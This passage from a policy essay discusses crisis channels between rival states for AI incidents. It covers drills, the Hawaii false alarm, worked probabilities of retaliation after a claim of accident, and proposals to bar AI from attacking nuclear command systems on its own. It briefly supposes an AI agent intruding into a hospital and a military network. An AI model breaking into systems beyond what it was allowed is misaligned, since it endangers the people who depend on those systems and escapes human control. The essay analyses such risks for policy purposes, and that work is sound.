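Joint exercises can test the people as well as the line. In a useful exercise, each side would hold only half the facts, as the hospital and the engineer do. The organisers could include a forged notice, a false claim of accident, and a machine in a third country. Afterwards, the two offices could compare how long each step took and what each thought the other had asked for.

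People can mistake an exercise for a real event. In January 2018 a supervisor in Hawaii ran an unannounced drill using a recording that contained the words "this is not a drill". An officer on duty believed it and sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. The draft notice therefore states in its first line whether the event is real.

### Will rivals ever say enough?

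Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Four people at the 2024 talks in Geneva told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that neither government will tell the other anything the other couldn't have found out for itself, and that the channel therefore won't matter.

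But State A's draft contains almost nothing secret, and it would still help. In the original case, the hospital needed 24 hours to find out which machines the intruder had changed. With the draft at 12:30, its staff could check the listed addresses and cancel the password that afternoon, as could other hospitals using the same supplier. They wouldn't need to trust State A, because they could check each step on their own machines.

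Even an unsupported claim of accident can matter, because without it State B would have to interpret silence. If retaliating against an innocent country would do twice as much damage as failing to answer a real attack, State B should retaliate only when it thinks an attack is more than two-thirds likely. If State B starts from even odds, silence raises its estimate to 89 per cent and it retaliates, whereas an unsupported claim lowers the estimate to 39 per cent and it waits.

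The reply is weaker when relations are already bad, as they are between States A and B. If State B initially thinks an accident is only 20 per cent likely, an unsupported claim still leaves it thinking an attack is 72 per cent likely, and it retaliates. The kind of evidence described above would lower that estimate to 31 per cent. So a government can help with containment while keeping most of its secrets, but it may have to reveal more to prevent retaliation.

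A government or developer might use a crisis channel without trusting the other side. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which began in 2019, to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". That is encouraging, but scholars in a dialogue don't have to admit to an incident of their own, as the sender of a warning might.

The sceptic has a stronger case when an agent gets into a military network. Al-Sayed notes that some conventional military systems are entangled with those that control nuclear weapons. She adds that the American nuclear policy of 2022 suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack with strategic consequences, possibly including a cyberattack. The network's owner would be very reluctant to reveal which machine had failed or to let a rival's engineers explain how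 to repair it, and it might have only minutes to decide. A first notice could still arrive in time, but the supporting evidence probably could not. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings therefore also want limits that apply before anything goes wrong. Jiang would prohibit AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on them.
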